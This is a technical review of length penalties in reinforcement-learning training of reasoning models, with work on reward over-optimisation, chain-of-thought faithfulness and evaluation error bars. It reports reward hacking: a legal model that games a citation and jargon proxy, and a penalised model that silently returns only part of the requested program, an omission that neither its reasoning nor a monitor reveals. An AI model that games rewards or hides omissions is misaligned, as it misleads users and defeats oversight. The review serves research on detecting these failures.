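Jayabahu and Adeleke conclude that the plain penalty beat every per-problem budget, but it did so only on token use. Compared with the best budget, it used just 85 fewer tokens per answer and was 2.7 points less accurate. They put the sampling error at about four points, so the accuracy difference may be chance. A fairer conclusion is that the per-problem budgets brought no clear benefit over the plain penalty.

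That result is surprising because the budgets had looked better in an analysis before training. Jayabahu and Adeleke scored eight stored answers to each of 3,000 problems. With one length limit for all problems, about 52% of the groups contained eight identical scores, which provide no learning signal in GRPO. With a separate limit for each problem, only about 1% did. During training with the budgets, shorter answers almost always received higher advantages, yet the trained models' reasoning was still as long as that of the model trained with the plain penalty.

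Although the plain penalty reduced the average length, the median answer became 7.7% longer, rising from 4,100 to 4,414 tokens. The reduction came from the longest answers, especially those in which the model became confident of the right answer and then kept reasoning until it reached a wrong one. After training, the model continued for an average of 2,289 tokens past the point of confidence, down from 6,369.

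### Changes outside the accuracy score

In a 2026 LessWrong study, Luc Feron and a co-author looked for side effects of length penalties. They trained Qwen3-4B with Arora and Zanette's reward, using 2,400 problems from the same collection, and again did not divide by the standard deviation. Their most compressed model used about 15% of the original number of tokens. They saw no collapse, but they say they struggled to shorten the reasoning further without destroying the model's abilities.

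Their evidence that accuracy held is weak. They tested each checkpoint on AIME 2025 with one answer to each of its 30 problems, so a single answer changes the score by 3.3 points. At an accuracy of about 65%, the figure in Qwen's documentation for this model, the standard error is nearly nine points, so a real loss of ten points could easily go unnoticed.

On another task, the researchers gave the model a 2,500-token text with one misspelt word and asked it to count the spelling mistakes. The original model was right in 94% of 100 attempts, usually after checking each word. After 100 training steps at α = 0.4, it was right in 84%. In half the wrong attempts, the model had gone through the text paragraph by paragraph and found no mistakes. When they told it to work step by step, it returned to checking each word.

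The difference is about 2.3 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the test used a single text and compared the penalised model with the original one, not with a model trained without a penalty. Some of the drop could therefore come from the mathematics training itself.

In the second task, the model had to move one function out of a class and return the complete program. On two problems, the most compressed model wrote the new function correctly, copied the class up to the place where the old function had been, and often stopped there. When the researchers reordered the code so that a later part also needed editing, performance recovered fully.

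Feron and the co-author describe this as a mild form of laziness, because the model still made the changes that mattered. A user who asked for the whole program and received only part of it might not consider it mild. The model's reasoning did not mention the omission, and a second language model that read the reasoning could not detect it.

They also tested three models on 2,500 requests involving fraud or deception. The penalised models gave more curt refusals and fewer explained ones, but complied with about the same share of requests. The penalty is the likely cause, because the comparison here was with models trained without one. On 100 ordinary chat requests, a judge model found almost no difference in invented facts, confusion, tone or the amount of information, though a sample of that size would reveal only large changes.

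The penalty also made self-correction rarer. The researchers treated the word "wait" as a sign that the model was reconsidering a step. Its frequency per token fell during training, so shorter text alone does not explain the drop. Among correct answers to the same problem, the penalty favours the shortest, which used the word less often than the longest.

### Whether shorter reasoning is more faithful

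Reasoning is faithful if it reports what actually led to the answer. According to Feron and the co-author, Arora and Zanette found that a length penalty makes reasoning less faithful. Feron and the co-author found the opposite, mainly because they measured faithfulness differently.

Both teams used a test with misleading hints. The model answers a multiple-choice question first without a hint and then with one, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a particular option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the model's reasoning mentions that influence.

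Arora and Zanette searched the reasoning for words such as "Stanford" and "professor". Feron and a co-author used another language model to judge whether the reasoning gave the hint as a reason for the answer. If the model being tested mentions the professor, says it will think independently, and then chooses the professor's answer anyway, the keyword search counts the reasoning as faithful but the judge does not.

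Feron and the co-author applied both measures to the models that Arora and Zanette had trained. The keyword search gave results consistent with the earlier ones for all but one checkpoint, but faithfulness as measured by the judge rose with the strength of the penalty. The same models can therefore look less faithful by the keyword search and more faithful by the judge. The rates also changed considerably when the researchers moved the hint to a different part of the prompt.

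A keyword search has a weakness here because shorter reasoning has less room for passing mentions. Those mentions can still help an overseer who wants to know what the model detected, while the judge's measure suits one who wants to know the stated reason for the answer.

Shorter text explains only part of the increase in faithfulness that the judge found. Even among answers of similar length, the penalised Qwen3-4B was more faithful than the original. For the checkpoint with the strongest penalty, Feron and the co-author estimate that about 59% of the increase remained after they allowed for length. They have no convincing explanation for this remainder.

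NeuronFeed summarises other 2026 work that found penalised reasoning less informative to overseers.

### What the harmless runs have in common

Feron and a co-author followed Arora and Zanette's recipe closely, so their results do not independently confirm that length penalties are safe. Both teams started with models that already wrote long solutions and trained them for at most 160 steps. They penalised length only in correct answers, measuring it against other correct answers to the same problem. They left out the division by the standard deviation and added a small penalty for drifting away from the starting model.

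Of these choices, only the strength of the penalty and the division by the standard deviation have much direct evidence behind them. Arora and Zanette varied the strength, α, and found clear losses at the highest setting. When they restored the division in a comparison run, answers shortened rapidly and accuracy dropped sharply. This fits the earlier calculation that the division cancels the coefficient when every answer in a group is correct.

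Short training time is harder to rule out as the reason for the good results, because the correct-only penalties tested by Lee and colleagues and by Yuan and colleagues did harm in longer runs. But Lee and colleagues also divided by the standard deviation, and some of Yuan and colleagues' models started with much shorter answers, so neither comparison isolates the effect of training time.

It is also unclear how much the correct-only rule contributed, since neither team tried the same recipe with a penalty on wrong answers. Most of Nohara and colleagues' models stayed useful without that rule and with the division, so neither the rule nor leaving out the division is necessary for a harmless run of a few hundred steps. To find out which choices matter in longer training, researchers would need to run Arora and Zanette's recipe for more than 1,000 steps, change one choice at a time, and repeat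 each run with several random seeds.

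## Detecting over-optimisation by comparing the proxy with the true metric

To detect over-optimisation, developers have to measure the quality they care about separately from the reward. This is easy for mathematics problems, because they can test the model on new problems and ignore the length of its answers. Researchers first developed the method for rewards that are much harder to check.

### A gold model in place of human judges

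Many chat models learn from human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is a proxy for people's judgement. Finding out where it is wrong would require people to judge answers throughout training, which is expensive.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense by putting a second reward model in the place of the people:

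1. They took an existing reward model with 6 billion parameters, treated its scores as the truth and called it the gold model.
2. They generated 100,000 pairs of answers and marked the one in each pair that the gold model scored higher.
3. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these comparisons. These were the proxies.
4. They optimised a language model's answers against one proxy at a time, and recorded the gold score without using it in the optimisation.

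Optimising the proxy with either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling raised the gold score at first and later lowered it, while the proxy score kept rising. Best-of-n sampling means having the model write n answers and selecting the one with the highest proxy score.

To measure how far the optimisation had gone, Gao and colleagues used the KL divergence. It is 0 when the optimised model gives every answer the same probability as the starting model, and it grows as the two move apart. If d is the square root of the KL divergence and the gold score starts at 0, these formulas fit the gold score well:

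best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the early gain and β describes how quickly further optimisation erodes it. (Other papers use the same letters for penalty strengths.) The gold score peaks where its slope is zero, at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. It falls back to its starting value at twice the peak distance for best-of-n and at about 2.7 times the peak distance for reinforcement learning.

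Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the gold score for n up to 60,000. They also found that larger proxies, and proxies trained on more comparisons, were less prone to over-optimisation. The size of the language model made little difference, though they tried only two sizes.

KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing optimisation methods, because reinforcement learning produced a much larger divergence than best-of-n for the same gain. Gao and colleagues add that a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal while adding little KL. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues make the same objection to using KL as a warning sign, since it combines every kind of change into one number. This could matter under a length penalty, where a model might learn to stop early by changing its probabilities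 at only a few points in each answer.

The 2022 paper by Gao and colleagues gives answer length as an example of how a learned proxy fails. If the longer answers in a reward model's training data were usually better, the model may score longer answers higher, even when they are far longer than any in that data. Gao and colleagues had observed such very long answers in other experiments.

Correcting for length does not necessarily prevent over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's verdicts as the gold score. Adding a length correction changed the trade-off between KL and quality, but over-optimisation remained and may have become worse.

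### How far a learned proxy can take the model

Gao and colleagues did not find a clear formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues propose one. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, they argue that the best achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly like

√min(log M, K)

If answers vary in quality along a bell curve, the best of n random answers beats the average by an amount that grows like √(2 log n). A limit K on the KL divergence restricts how selective the model can be, and a limit on data restricts the number of answers, M, that the proxy can rank. The tighter limit determines the gain. Once K is well above log M, further optimisation adds nothing and risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

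Aouad and colleagues tested the part about data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then used each proxy to choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. Over that range, the number of comparisons, M, grows 500-fold, while √(log M) grows by 40%.

The formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the peak gold score with noise-free labels, and about 95% to 96% with noisy ones. The square root itself has less support, because plain log M fitted about as well for the smallest proxy, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. The experiments selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model, and Aouad and colleagues leave tests with policy training to future work.

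None of this helps with choosing λ. The law describes how much a reward model can learn from comparisons, but a length penalty is not trained on them, so collecting more data will not make it a better proxy.

### An exact account of the gap

A hand-written penalty has a large advantage over a learned proxy, which is that developers know exactly how it differs from correctness. For the reward c − λL,

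change in proxy = change in accuracy − λ × change in mean length

The equation holds exactly if all three numbers come from the same answers. Any rise in the proxy can then be split into a part due to accuracy and a part due to length, without fitting a curve or estimating KL.

The gap between the proxy and the true metric doesn't reliably indicate over-optimisation. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) locates the onset of reward hacking partly by the average difference between a biased reward and a clean one. For c − λL, that difference is −λ times the mean length, so it rises whenever answers get shorter, whether or not accuracy suffers. The paper also requires a second signal, the share of high-scoring answers that use the shortcut. Under a length penalty, the matching signal would be the share of high-scoring rollouts that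 state an answer with hardly any reasoning.

If the penalty applies only to correct answers, so that a correct answer of length L scores 1 − λL and a wrong one scores 0, the average reward is accuracy × (1 − λ × the mean length of correct answers). With Arora and Zanette's relative penalty, the average reward barely changes when answers get shorter overall, so developers have to track length directly.

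### The account applied to a run that collapsed

The equation can be applied to GRPO+LP, the run by Lee and colleagues that ended with very short answers and much lower accuracy. In that run λ was about 0.000037. The proxy values below leave out the formatting reward:

| Test | Proxy: before → step 400 → step 1,200 | Accuracy at the same points |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.685 → 0.748 → 0.659 | 88.8% → 86.8% → 68.0% |
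| MATH-Hard | 0.473 → 0.588 → 0.367 | 76.4% → 77.8% → 40.2% |
| OlympiadBench | 0.202 → 0.280 → 0.280 | 55.3% → 54.2% → 32.5% |
| AIME 2025 | −0.187 → −0.126 → −0.066 | 30.0% → 30.0% → 0.0% |

On MATH-500, answers became 2,274 tokens shorter by step 400, which added 0.083 to the proxy, while the drop in accuracy subtracted 0.020. The proxy rose by 0.063 even though accuracy fell, which looks like over-optimisation if correctness was the aim. With the same reduction in length, the proxy would still have risen if accuracy had dropped by 8 points.

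Between steps 400 and 1,200, the answers shortened by another 2,718 tokens, which added 0.100 to the proxy, but the drop in accuracy subtracted 0.188. The proxy fell below its starting value, so this phase was a collapse.

Results for the second phase are more mixed on the harder tests. On OlympiadBench, the proxy was the same at step 1,200 as at step 400 because the saving in tokens almost exactly cancelled a 22-point loss of accuracy. On AIME 2025, the proxy kept rising as the model went from solving nine problems to solving none. The reward can therefore explain why the model gave up on the hardest problems, but not why it lost accuracy on MATH-500 and MATH-Hard, where the old behaviour scored higher on the proxy.

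In the run without a penalty, accuracy on MATH-500 was still 88.8% at step 1,000, but answers averaged 4,091 tokens. Its score under the penalised reward, which it never trained on, would be 0.738. Most of the penalised run's rise to 0.748 in the first phase might therefore have happened without the penalty. Compared with this control, the penalty shortened answers by an average of 812 tokens and lowered accuracy by two points, although the two checkpoints come from different stages of training.

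These proxy values are estimates from test data, and the reward in training could have moved differently for several reasons:

- The training problems were a different set, perhaps with a different mix of easy and hard.
- Lee and colleagues let test answers run to 16,384 tokens, twice the training limit. Many of the long answers to AIME problems would have been cut off in training, where the penalty could not exceed 0.3.
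- Shortening could reduce the number of answers cut off in training, which would raise training accuracy without raising test accuracy.
- The reward counted only reasoning tokens, while the published lengths include the final response.
- In training, the model sampled its answers at random. In the tests, it always chose the most probable next token.
- The formatting reward was worth as much as a correct answer, so a change in how often the model used the right format could outweigh everything in the table.

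Lee and colleagues also picked out step 400 afterwards as the peak before the collapse, so it shows the run at a favourable moment.

### A procedure for developers

Most of these uncertainties disappear if developers record the right numbers during the run:

1. **Decide what would count as harm.** Before training, write down the largest loss of accuracy that a given saving in tokens would justify.
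2. **Log every part of the reward separately.** Record correctness, the length term and any formatting reward, along with the lengths of correct and wrong answers and the share of answers that hit the limit.
3. **Test on held-out problems without the penalty.** Score only correctness, and allow far more tokens than in training, so that the limit doesn't decide the result. It helps to read the final answers with a different program from the one that computes the reward, since a model can learn to suit one checker.
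4. **Train a control with λ = 0.** Use the same starting model, problems, algorithm and number of steps, and compare the two runs at equal steps. Several random seeds for each are better than one.
5. **Split the results by difficulty.** Sort the problems by how often the starting model solves them, and use separate answers for the sorting and for the baseline. Otherwise some problems will land in the easy group through luck and appear to get harder later.
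6. **Count the groups in which only length differs.** These are the groups whose answers are all right or all wrong.

Training often shortens answers even without a length penalty, so a control run without one is needed to measure the penalty's effect. Accuracy also needs to be split by problem difficulty, because an average can hide a drop in accuracy on the hardest problems, as it did in Liu and colleagues' experiments with a fixed length limit.

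Lee and colleagues used a slightly different measure as an early warning, the share of groups in which all rewards are equal. This share stayed below 35% in stable runs, but in collapsing runs it passed 50% about 200 steps before accuracy fell.

It is unclear how this works for GRPO+LP, because wrong answers of different lengths get different rewards in that run. A group of wrong answers therefore has equal rewards only if all 16 have the same length. Counting groups by correctness avoids this problem, but the same 50% threshold may not apply.

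A fixed stopping rule is also useful. Lee and colleagues define collapse as mean reasoning length below a threshold, for example 500 tokens on MATH-500, together with accuracy that stays at least 5% below its peak for 200 steps or more. Several runs they call collapsed still produced responses averaging 900 to 1,450 tokens in total. Either much of that text came after the reasoning, or they applied the rule loosely.

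With proxy, accuracy and length in hand, most runs under c − λL fit one of these rows:

| Proxy | Accuracy | Mean length | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Down | Better and shorter answers; the control shows how much of this the penalty caused |
| Up | Up | Flat or up | The model has learned to solve more problems |
| Up | Flat | Down | A wanted saving if brevity was a goal; over-optimisation if only correctness was |
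| Up | Down | Down | Over-optimisation, unless the developers accepted this trade in advance |
| Flat | Down | Down | The model is giving up accuracy at exactly the rate λ allows |
| Down | Down | Sharply down | Collapse; look at the algorithm and the training set-up as well as the reward |
| Down | Up | Up | The model is more accurate, but the extra tokens cost more than the reward allows |
| Down | Down | Up | Rambling or a failed run; check how many answers hit the limit |
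| Up | Down | Up | Impossible on the same answers, so there is a mistake in the logs |

In the row where accuracy and length both rise and the proxy falls, developers who pick the checkpoint with the highest proxy would discard the more accurate model. They should choose by held-out accuracy, or by the trade-off between accuracy and length that they wrote down, and confirm the choice on problems they did not use to make it.

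### How large a change has to be

Every row of the table depends on whether accuracy really changed, and tests of a few hundred problems are noisy. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the test problems as a random draw from a much larger supply of possible problems. The standard error says how far the measured accuracy would typically land from the model's accuracy on that whole supply. For one right-or-wrong answer per problem, it is

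√(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the accuracy and n the number of problems. At 88.8% on 500 problems it is 1.4 percentage points. At 30% on the 30 problems of AIME it is 8.4 points.

The usual standard error for a difference between two models combines their separate standard errors. In the GRPO+LP run, accuracy on MATH-500 first fell from 88.8% to 86.8%. The standard error of that drop is 2.1 points, about as large as the drop itself, so the drop is within noise. The later fall, from 86.8% to 68.0%, is about seven times its standard error.

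A paired test is more sensitive. Both versions of the model answered the same 500 problems, and those that both solved or both failed say nothing about which is better. Only the problems whose result changed matter. McNemar's test asks how likely such an uneven split would be if each change were equally likely to go either way. A net loss of ten problems can come about in many ways:

| Solved only before | Solved only after | Chance of a split at least this uneven |
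|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.2% |
| 15 | 5 | 4% |
| 30 | 20 | 20% |

We can't tell which row applies from the two accuracies alone. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives a rule of thumb based on more than 100,000 pairs of models: the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of one model's accuracy. On MATH-500 this would be 1.4 points, which corresponds to about 50 changed problems, as in the last row, so the drop would still be within noise. But two checkpoints of the same model may agree more often than the typical pair, so fewer problems may have changed.

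AIME has far fewer problems, but its final result is clearer. The model solved none of them at step 1,200, so it had lost nine problems and gained none. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split that uneven would occur only 0.4% of the time.

A change that is within noise can still be a real loss of accuracy. With a standard error of 1.4 points, the 95% interval for the MATH-500 change runs from a loss of 4.8 points to a gain of 0.8. A developer who had agreed to lose at most two points could not claim success from this test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles this problem by fixing in advance the largest difference that counts as no difference, then testing whether the data rule out a larger one.

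Lee and colleagues say that reliably detecting a 1% to 2% difference in accuracy would take a test of about 2,000 problems. By Wang's rule, 2,000 is about right for an 80% chance of detecting a two-point drop from 88.8%, but detecting a one-point drop would take nearly 8,000.

Sampling several answers to each problem also helps, up to a point. With k answers per problem, Miller gives the variance of the measured accuracy as

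(variance between problems + variance within problems / k) / n

If the model's chances of solving the problems are spread evenly from 0 to 1, sampling two answers per problem instead of one cuts the variance by a third, and sampling four cuts it by half. Sampling more answers can never cut it by more than two-thirds, because the variance from the choice of problems remains.

Sampling more answers per problem helps more in paired comparisons, where much of the variation between problems cancels out. Wang found that on MATH-500 the randomness of the answers typically contributes more than twice as much standard error as the choice of problems. With enough answers per problem, the error in our example could drop from 1.4 points to about 0.6. In a coding example, Wang averaged each problem's results over five neighbouring checkpoints, which increased the difference between two training runs from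 1.7 standard errors to 3.5. However, averaging checkpoints would make a sudden collapse harder to see.

Answers to the same problem are correlated, so treating them as independent makes the standard error look too small. If a model gives 64 answers to each of 30 AIME problems and gets 30% right, treating all 1,920 answers as independent gives a standard error of about one percentage point. If half of the variance comes from differences between problems, the actual standard error is about six points. Averaging the answers to each problem first, then computing the standard error from the 30 averages, avoids this mistake.

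Plotting accuracy against training steps doesn't reveal the error that comes from the choice of problems. Wang points out that such a curve uses the same problems at every step, so its fluctuations come from randomness in the answers and the training. A smooth curve can therefore still misstate accuracy on new problems by several percentage points.

Published error bars may be too narrow as well. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If a reported standard error of 1.4 points were 50% too small, the true one would be 2.8 points. According to *evalci* (2026), a software library for these calculations, a two-point gap is often within noise even on a few thousand items.

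### A legal model that stopped answering

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) logged both a proxy and a true reward in an extreme case. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B, an open model, on yes-or-no legal questions. The proxy counted citations, legal jargon and words, so length raised the reward, and it did not depend on whether the answer was right. Over the 476 training steps, the smoothed proxy rose from −0.5 to +1.7, while the true reward stayed flat near 0.

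Although the line was flat, accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50.0% to 7.2%. After training, the model got 141 questions wrong that it had previously got right, and 4 right that it had previously got wrong. Chance could not plausibly explain this difference.

The true reward did not show how far the share of correct answers had fallen, because Sahoo and Shenk scored a right answer as 1, a wrong answer as −1 and no answer as 0. Before training, the model was right on 50% of the questions and wrong on 40%, for an average score of 0.10. After training, it was right on about 7% and wrong on about 4%, for an average of 0.03. On this scale, a model that guesses at random and a model that never answers both score 0. For a user who needs an answer, the share of questions answered correctly is a better measure.

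Nearly all of the loss came from missing answers. The share of responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 90.0% to 10.9%. Of the 35 or so responses that still had one, 65.7% were correct, up from 55.6%. On a smaller test, however, accuracy among properly formatted answers fell, with only one of five correct.

The token limit may be the cause. The instructions told the model to put its answer last, and responses were limited to 256 tokens but averaged 250 in the second half of training. The reward for length was still increasing at that point, so the model used nearly all the tokens available and the answer line was often missing. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they can't tell whether the model learned to avoid committing to an answer or ran out of tokens, and that a test with a higher limit would help settle it. They also did only one training run.

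One warning sign, a score meant to measure how lawyerly a response looks, failed because it depended almost entirely on length, which the proxy also rewarded. After training, nearly every response scored close to the maximum, so the score no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Any monitor can fail this way if it measures something the proxy rewards.

### Testing the correlation and the Regret Gap

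Sahoo and Shenk propose two further diagnostics that compare the proxy with the true reward. The first is the rolling correlation between the proxy and the true reward over the latest 128 responses. They expect it to be near 1 for a good reward and near 0 or below for a bad one. At the end of their run, the correlation was −0.02.

That correlation means little by itself. A correlation computed from 128 responses has a standard error of about 0.09, even if the responses are independent. If only about a tenth of the responses contained answers, as in the final test, around 14 of the 128 would have a nonzero true reward. If none did, the correlation would be undefined. The correlation also stayed near 0 throughout the run, as we would expect of a reward that ignores correctness, so it could not have shown when training went wrong.

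Under c − λL the correlation can fail in the opposite direction. Suppose that length is unrelated to correctness within each test of the GRPO+LP run, and that the lengths on MATH-500 have a standard deviation of 2,500 tokens at step 400 and 500 tokens at step 1,200. The correlation between reward and correctness would be 0.97 at step 400 and 0.999 at step 1,200. It would be higher after the collapse, wrongly suggesting a better proxy, because when answers have similar lengths, almost all the variation in reward comes from correctness. A correlation compares individual answers at one stage of training, so it can miss over-optimisation, which is a change in the averages between stages.

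The second diagnostic, the Regret Gap, does look at change over time:

Regret Gap = change in proxy − α × change in true reward

Here α converts the true reward to the proxy's scale. Sahoo and Shenk estimate it from the first tenth of training, when they assume the two rewards still move together. The estimate is the covariance of the two smoothed rewards divided by the variance of the true reward. The gap ended at 1.1, which they interpret as 1.1 units of proxy reward without a matching gain in true reward.

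When the true reward barely varies, this estimate divides by a number close to zero, so α can be very large or have the wrong sign. The reported figures suggest something like this happened. If the smoothed proxy ended near its reported high of 1.7, it had risen by 2.2, so the α term must have removed about 1.1. If the true reward moved by perhaps 0.1, α would need a magnitude of about 11.

The assumption about early training also looks wrong for this run. Between steps 15 and 45, within the first tenth of training, accuracy on 84 held-out questions dropped from 50.0% to 33.3% while the proxy rose. If the two rewards move in opposite directions during calibration, α is negative, and any later fall in the true reward makes the Regret Gap smaller.

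We don't need to estimate α for a length-penalised reward, because correctness has a weight of 1 in c − λL. The Regret Gap then equals λ times the reduction in mean length, so a 1,000-token reduction that doesn't lower accuracy produces the same Regret Gap as one that lowers it by ten points.

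## Reward designs that put correctness first

Researchers have tried several ways to keep a length penalty from outweighing correctness. Some designs change which answers the penalty applies to or how the algorithm compares rewards. Others adjust the penalty during training or replace it with a token limit. Most of the results come from the teams that proposed the designs, and those teams usually ran the rival methods themselves.

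One way to check each design is to apply it to the earlier group of four wrong rollouts, which are 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens long. Under c − λL, GRPO gives the shortest an advantage of +1.34 and the longest −1.34, however small λ is.

### Penalising length only in correct answers

The simplest change is a correct-only penalty:

R = c(1 − λL)

As explained earlier, this gives the four wrong rollouts advantages of 0, but four correct ones would still get advantages from +1.34 to −1.34.

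The expected reward on a problem becomes p(L)(1 − λL), which is highest where

p′(L)/p(L) = λ/(1 − λL)

Under the plain penalty, a token is worth writing if it adds more than λ to the chance of a correct answer. Under this design, its worth depends on how much it raises that chance relative to the current value. When the chance is close to 0, the expected penalty is too, so some reasoning always raises the expected reward if it can help at all. For the curve p(L) = a(1 − exp(−L/τ)), the best length does not depend on the ceiling a, so a low success rate alone does not shorten the best answer.

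For the easy problem (a = 0.95, τ = 500) and the hard one (a = 0.3, τ = 4,000), the best lengths and the accuracy at those lengths are:

| Reward | Easy problem | Hard problem | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3,000 tokens, 94.8% | 8,000 tokens, 25.9% | 60.4% |
| Plain penalty, λ = 0.0001 | 1,472 tokens, 90.0% | 0 tokens, 0% | 45.0% |
| Correct-only, λ = 0.0001 | 1,448 tokens, 89.8% | 3,760 tokens, 18.3% | 54.0% |
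| Correct-only, λ = 0.00003 | 2,076 tokens, 93.5% | 7,973 tokens, 25.9% | 59.7% |

At λ = 0.0001, the model still attempts the hard problem, but it shortens its answers at the expense of correctness. Its expected reward on that problem rises from 0.05 to 0.11 while its accuracy falls from 26% to 18%. A penalty applied only to correct answers can therefore still cause over-optimisation. The coefficient must also be small enough that correct answers have a higher reward than wrong ones, since at λ = 0.0001 a correct answer of more than 10,000 tokens has a negative reward.

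Arora and Zanette's relative penalty avoids that last problem because it never removes the whole reward. But *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* reports a test of it at step 800, rather than the original 100. On MATH-500, ordinary GRPO scored 87.2% with 5,788 tokens per answer. The penalty reduced this to 60.5% and 1,265 tokens at α = 0.2, and even at α = 0.01 accuracy was 76.0%. On AIME 2024, all three models scored about 41%.

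An α of 0.01 removes at most 1% of the reward for a correct answer, so an 11-point loss in accuracy seems disproportionately large. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would explain the loss if the experiment used it, because α cancels out in groups where every answer is correct. Such groups come mostly from easy problems, and the loss was on the easier test.

Training can favour short correct answers only if some appear among the rollouts, and reasoning models rarely write them. JET, the method Han, Huang and colleagues (2025) propose in *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, therefore cuts some rollouts off early and inserts a sentence stating that the model has enough information to answer. The shortest correct answer then gets the largest bonus, the longest correct answer gets a guaranteed minimum bonus, and wrong answers get no bonus.

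For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, they compare JET with training by DAPO, which lacks both the early cut-offs and this bonus:

| Test | Before training | DAPO | JET |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.0% / 469 tokens | 90.1% / 583 | 86.1% / 324 |
| MATH-500 | 92.0% / 2,918 | 91.6% / 2,720 | 91.2% / 2,091 |
| AIME 2024 | 51.3% / 9,812 | 53.3% / 8,414 | 54.0% / 7,981 |

On AIME, most of the shortening also occurred under DAPO. On GSM8K, JET loses little accuracy relative to the starting model but is four points less accurate than DAPO. Han and colleagues also found that cutting rollouts off at several points worked better than cutting them at one fixed point or not at all. They compared bonuses that fall linearly, exponentially or along an S-shaped curve as length increases, and preferred the linear bonus for its balance of accuracy and length. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of withholding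 the bonus from wrong answers.

### Multiplying the reward instead of subtracting from it

A correct-only rule needs a reward that is either 0 or 1. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* extends the idea to graded rewards by multiplying. Its method, GR³, uses

R = (task reward) / (1 + αL/L̄)

where L̄ is the average length in the group and α is 0.33. An answer of average length keeps 75% of its task reward, and one three times as long keeps half. The four wrong rollouts all score 0, because multiplying 0 by anything leaves 0.

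With a 0/1 reward, this is another correct-only penalty. If all four rollouts were correct, their advantages would be +1.43, +0.35, −0.53 and −1.25, much as before. The method therefore drops groups in which every answer earns the full reward. A short trial at the start of training sets α to the largest value at which a correct answer of average length has a non-negative advantage in at least 99.9% of cases.

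The results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B are among the best for any of these designs:

| Test | Before training | GRPO, no length term | GR³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 52.4% / 13,213 tokens | 57.1% / 11,079 | 60.1% / 7,923 |
| AIME 2025 | 39.4% / 14,032 | 44.7% / 12,540 | 46.9% / 8,582 |
| MATH-500 | 92.1% / 3,994 | 92.1% / 5,006 | 94.0% / 1,764 |

Unlike many others, this comparison includes a run without a length term. The paper suggests that GR³ does better because shorter answers concentrate the learning signal on the steps that matter, but it doesn't test this explanation separately. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the same model scored 41.6% with GR³ and 42.4% with GRPO, but it used about a third fewer tokens with GR³.

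GR³ also worked with a learned reward model that favoured long answers. Ordinary GRPO doubled the length of Qwen3-8B's answers on a chat test, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. With GR³, the length barely changed and the score was higher (92.8 compared with 90.6).

The formula still has two weaknesses. Because the penalty depends on L/L̄, saving 100 tokens raises the reward ten times as much when answers average 500 tokens as when they average 5,000. The formula also requires rewards of at least 0. If a wrong answer scored −1, multiplying by the penalty would bring long wrong answers closer to 0 than short ones, which would reward the model for making wrong answers longer.

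### Separate signals for correctness and length

GDPO, the algorithm by Liu and colleagues, standardises each reward within the group before adding them:

advantage = w₁ × standardised correctness + w₂ × standardised length reward

It then rescales the sums across the whole batch. If the length reward is −λL, the four wrong rollouts are still ranked by length, because their standardised correctness is 0 while their standardised length rewards run from +1.34 to −1.34. Standardising the rewards separately also cancels λ in all the other groups, so only the weight w₂ controls the penalty's strength.

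When two correct answers are too long and a wrong one is short enough, their summed rewards tie. GDPO with equal weights does not help in this case, although Liu and colleagues claim that it does. The standardised correctness values are +0.71, +0.71 and −1.41, and the standardised length values are −0.71, −0.71 and +1.41, so they cancel for each answer.

The more important change is to give the length reward only to correct answers. Liu and colleagues call this conditioning the easier reward on the harder one. Suppose the length reward is 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens, and a group contains two correct answers, one of them over the limit, and two wrong answers within it. Before the batch rescaling, the advantages are:

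| Answer | GRPO | GDPO | GRPO, conditioned | GDPO, conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, within the limit | +1.73 | +1.58 | +1.51 | +2.73 |
| Correct, over the limit | −0.58 | −0.73 | +0.30 | +0.42 |
| Wrong, within the limit (two) | −0.58 | −0.42 | −0.90 | −1.58 |

GRPO ranks the long correct answer the same as a wrong one when wrong answers can also earn the length reward, and GDPO ranks it even lower. If the length reward is conditioned on correctness, so that wrong answers can't earn it, both algorithms rank the answers properly and give the four wrong rollouts advantages of 0.

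Conditioning the length term on correctness also lets the model gain reward by continuing to work on problems it rarely solves within the limit. At equal weights, going over the limit raises the expected reward if the extra tokens more than double the chance of a correct answer, whereas without conditioning it never does.

On AIME 2024, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gave these results:

| Training | Accuracy | Answers over 4,000 tokens |
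|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, conditioned | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, conditioned | 57.7% | 12.3% |

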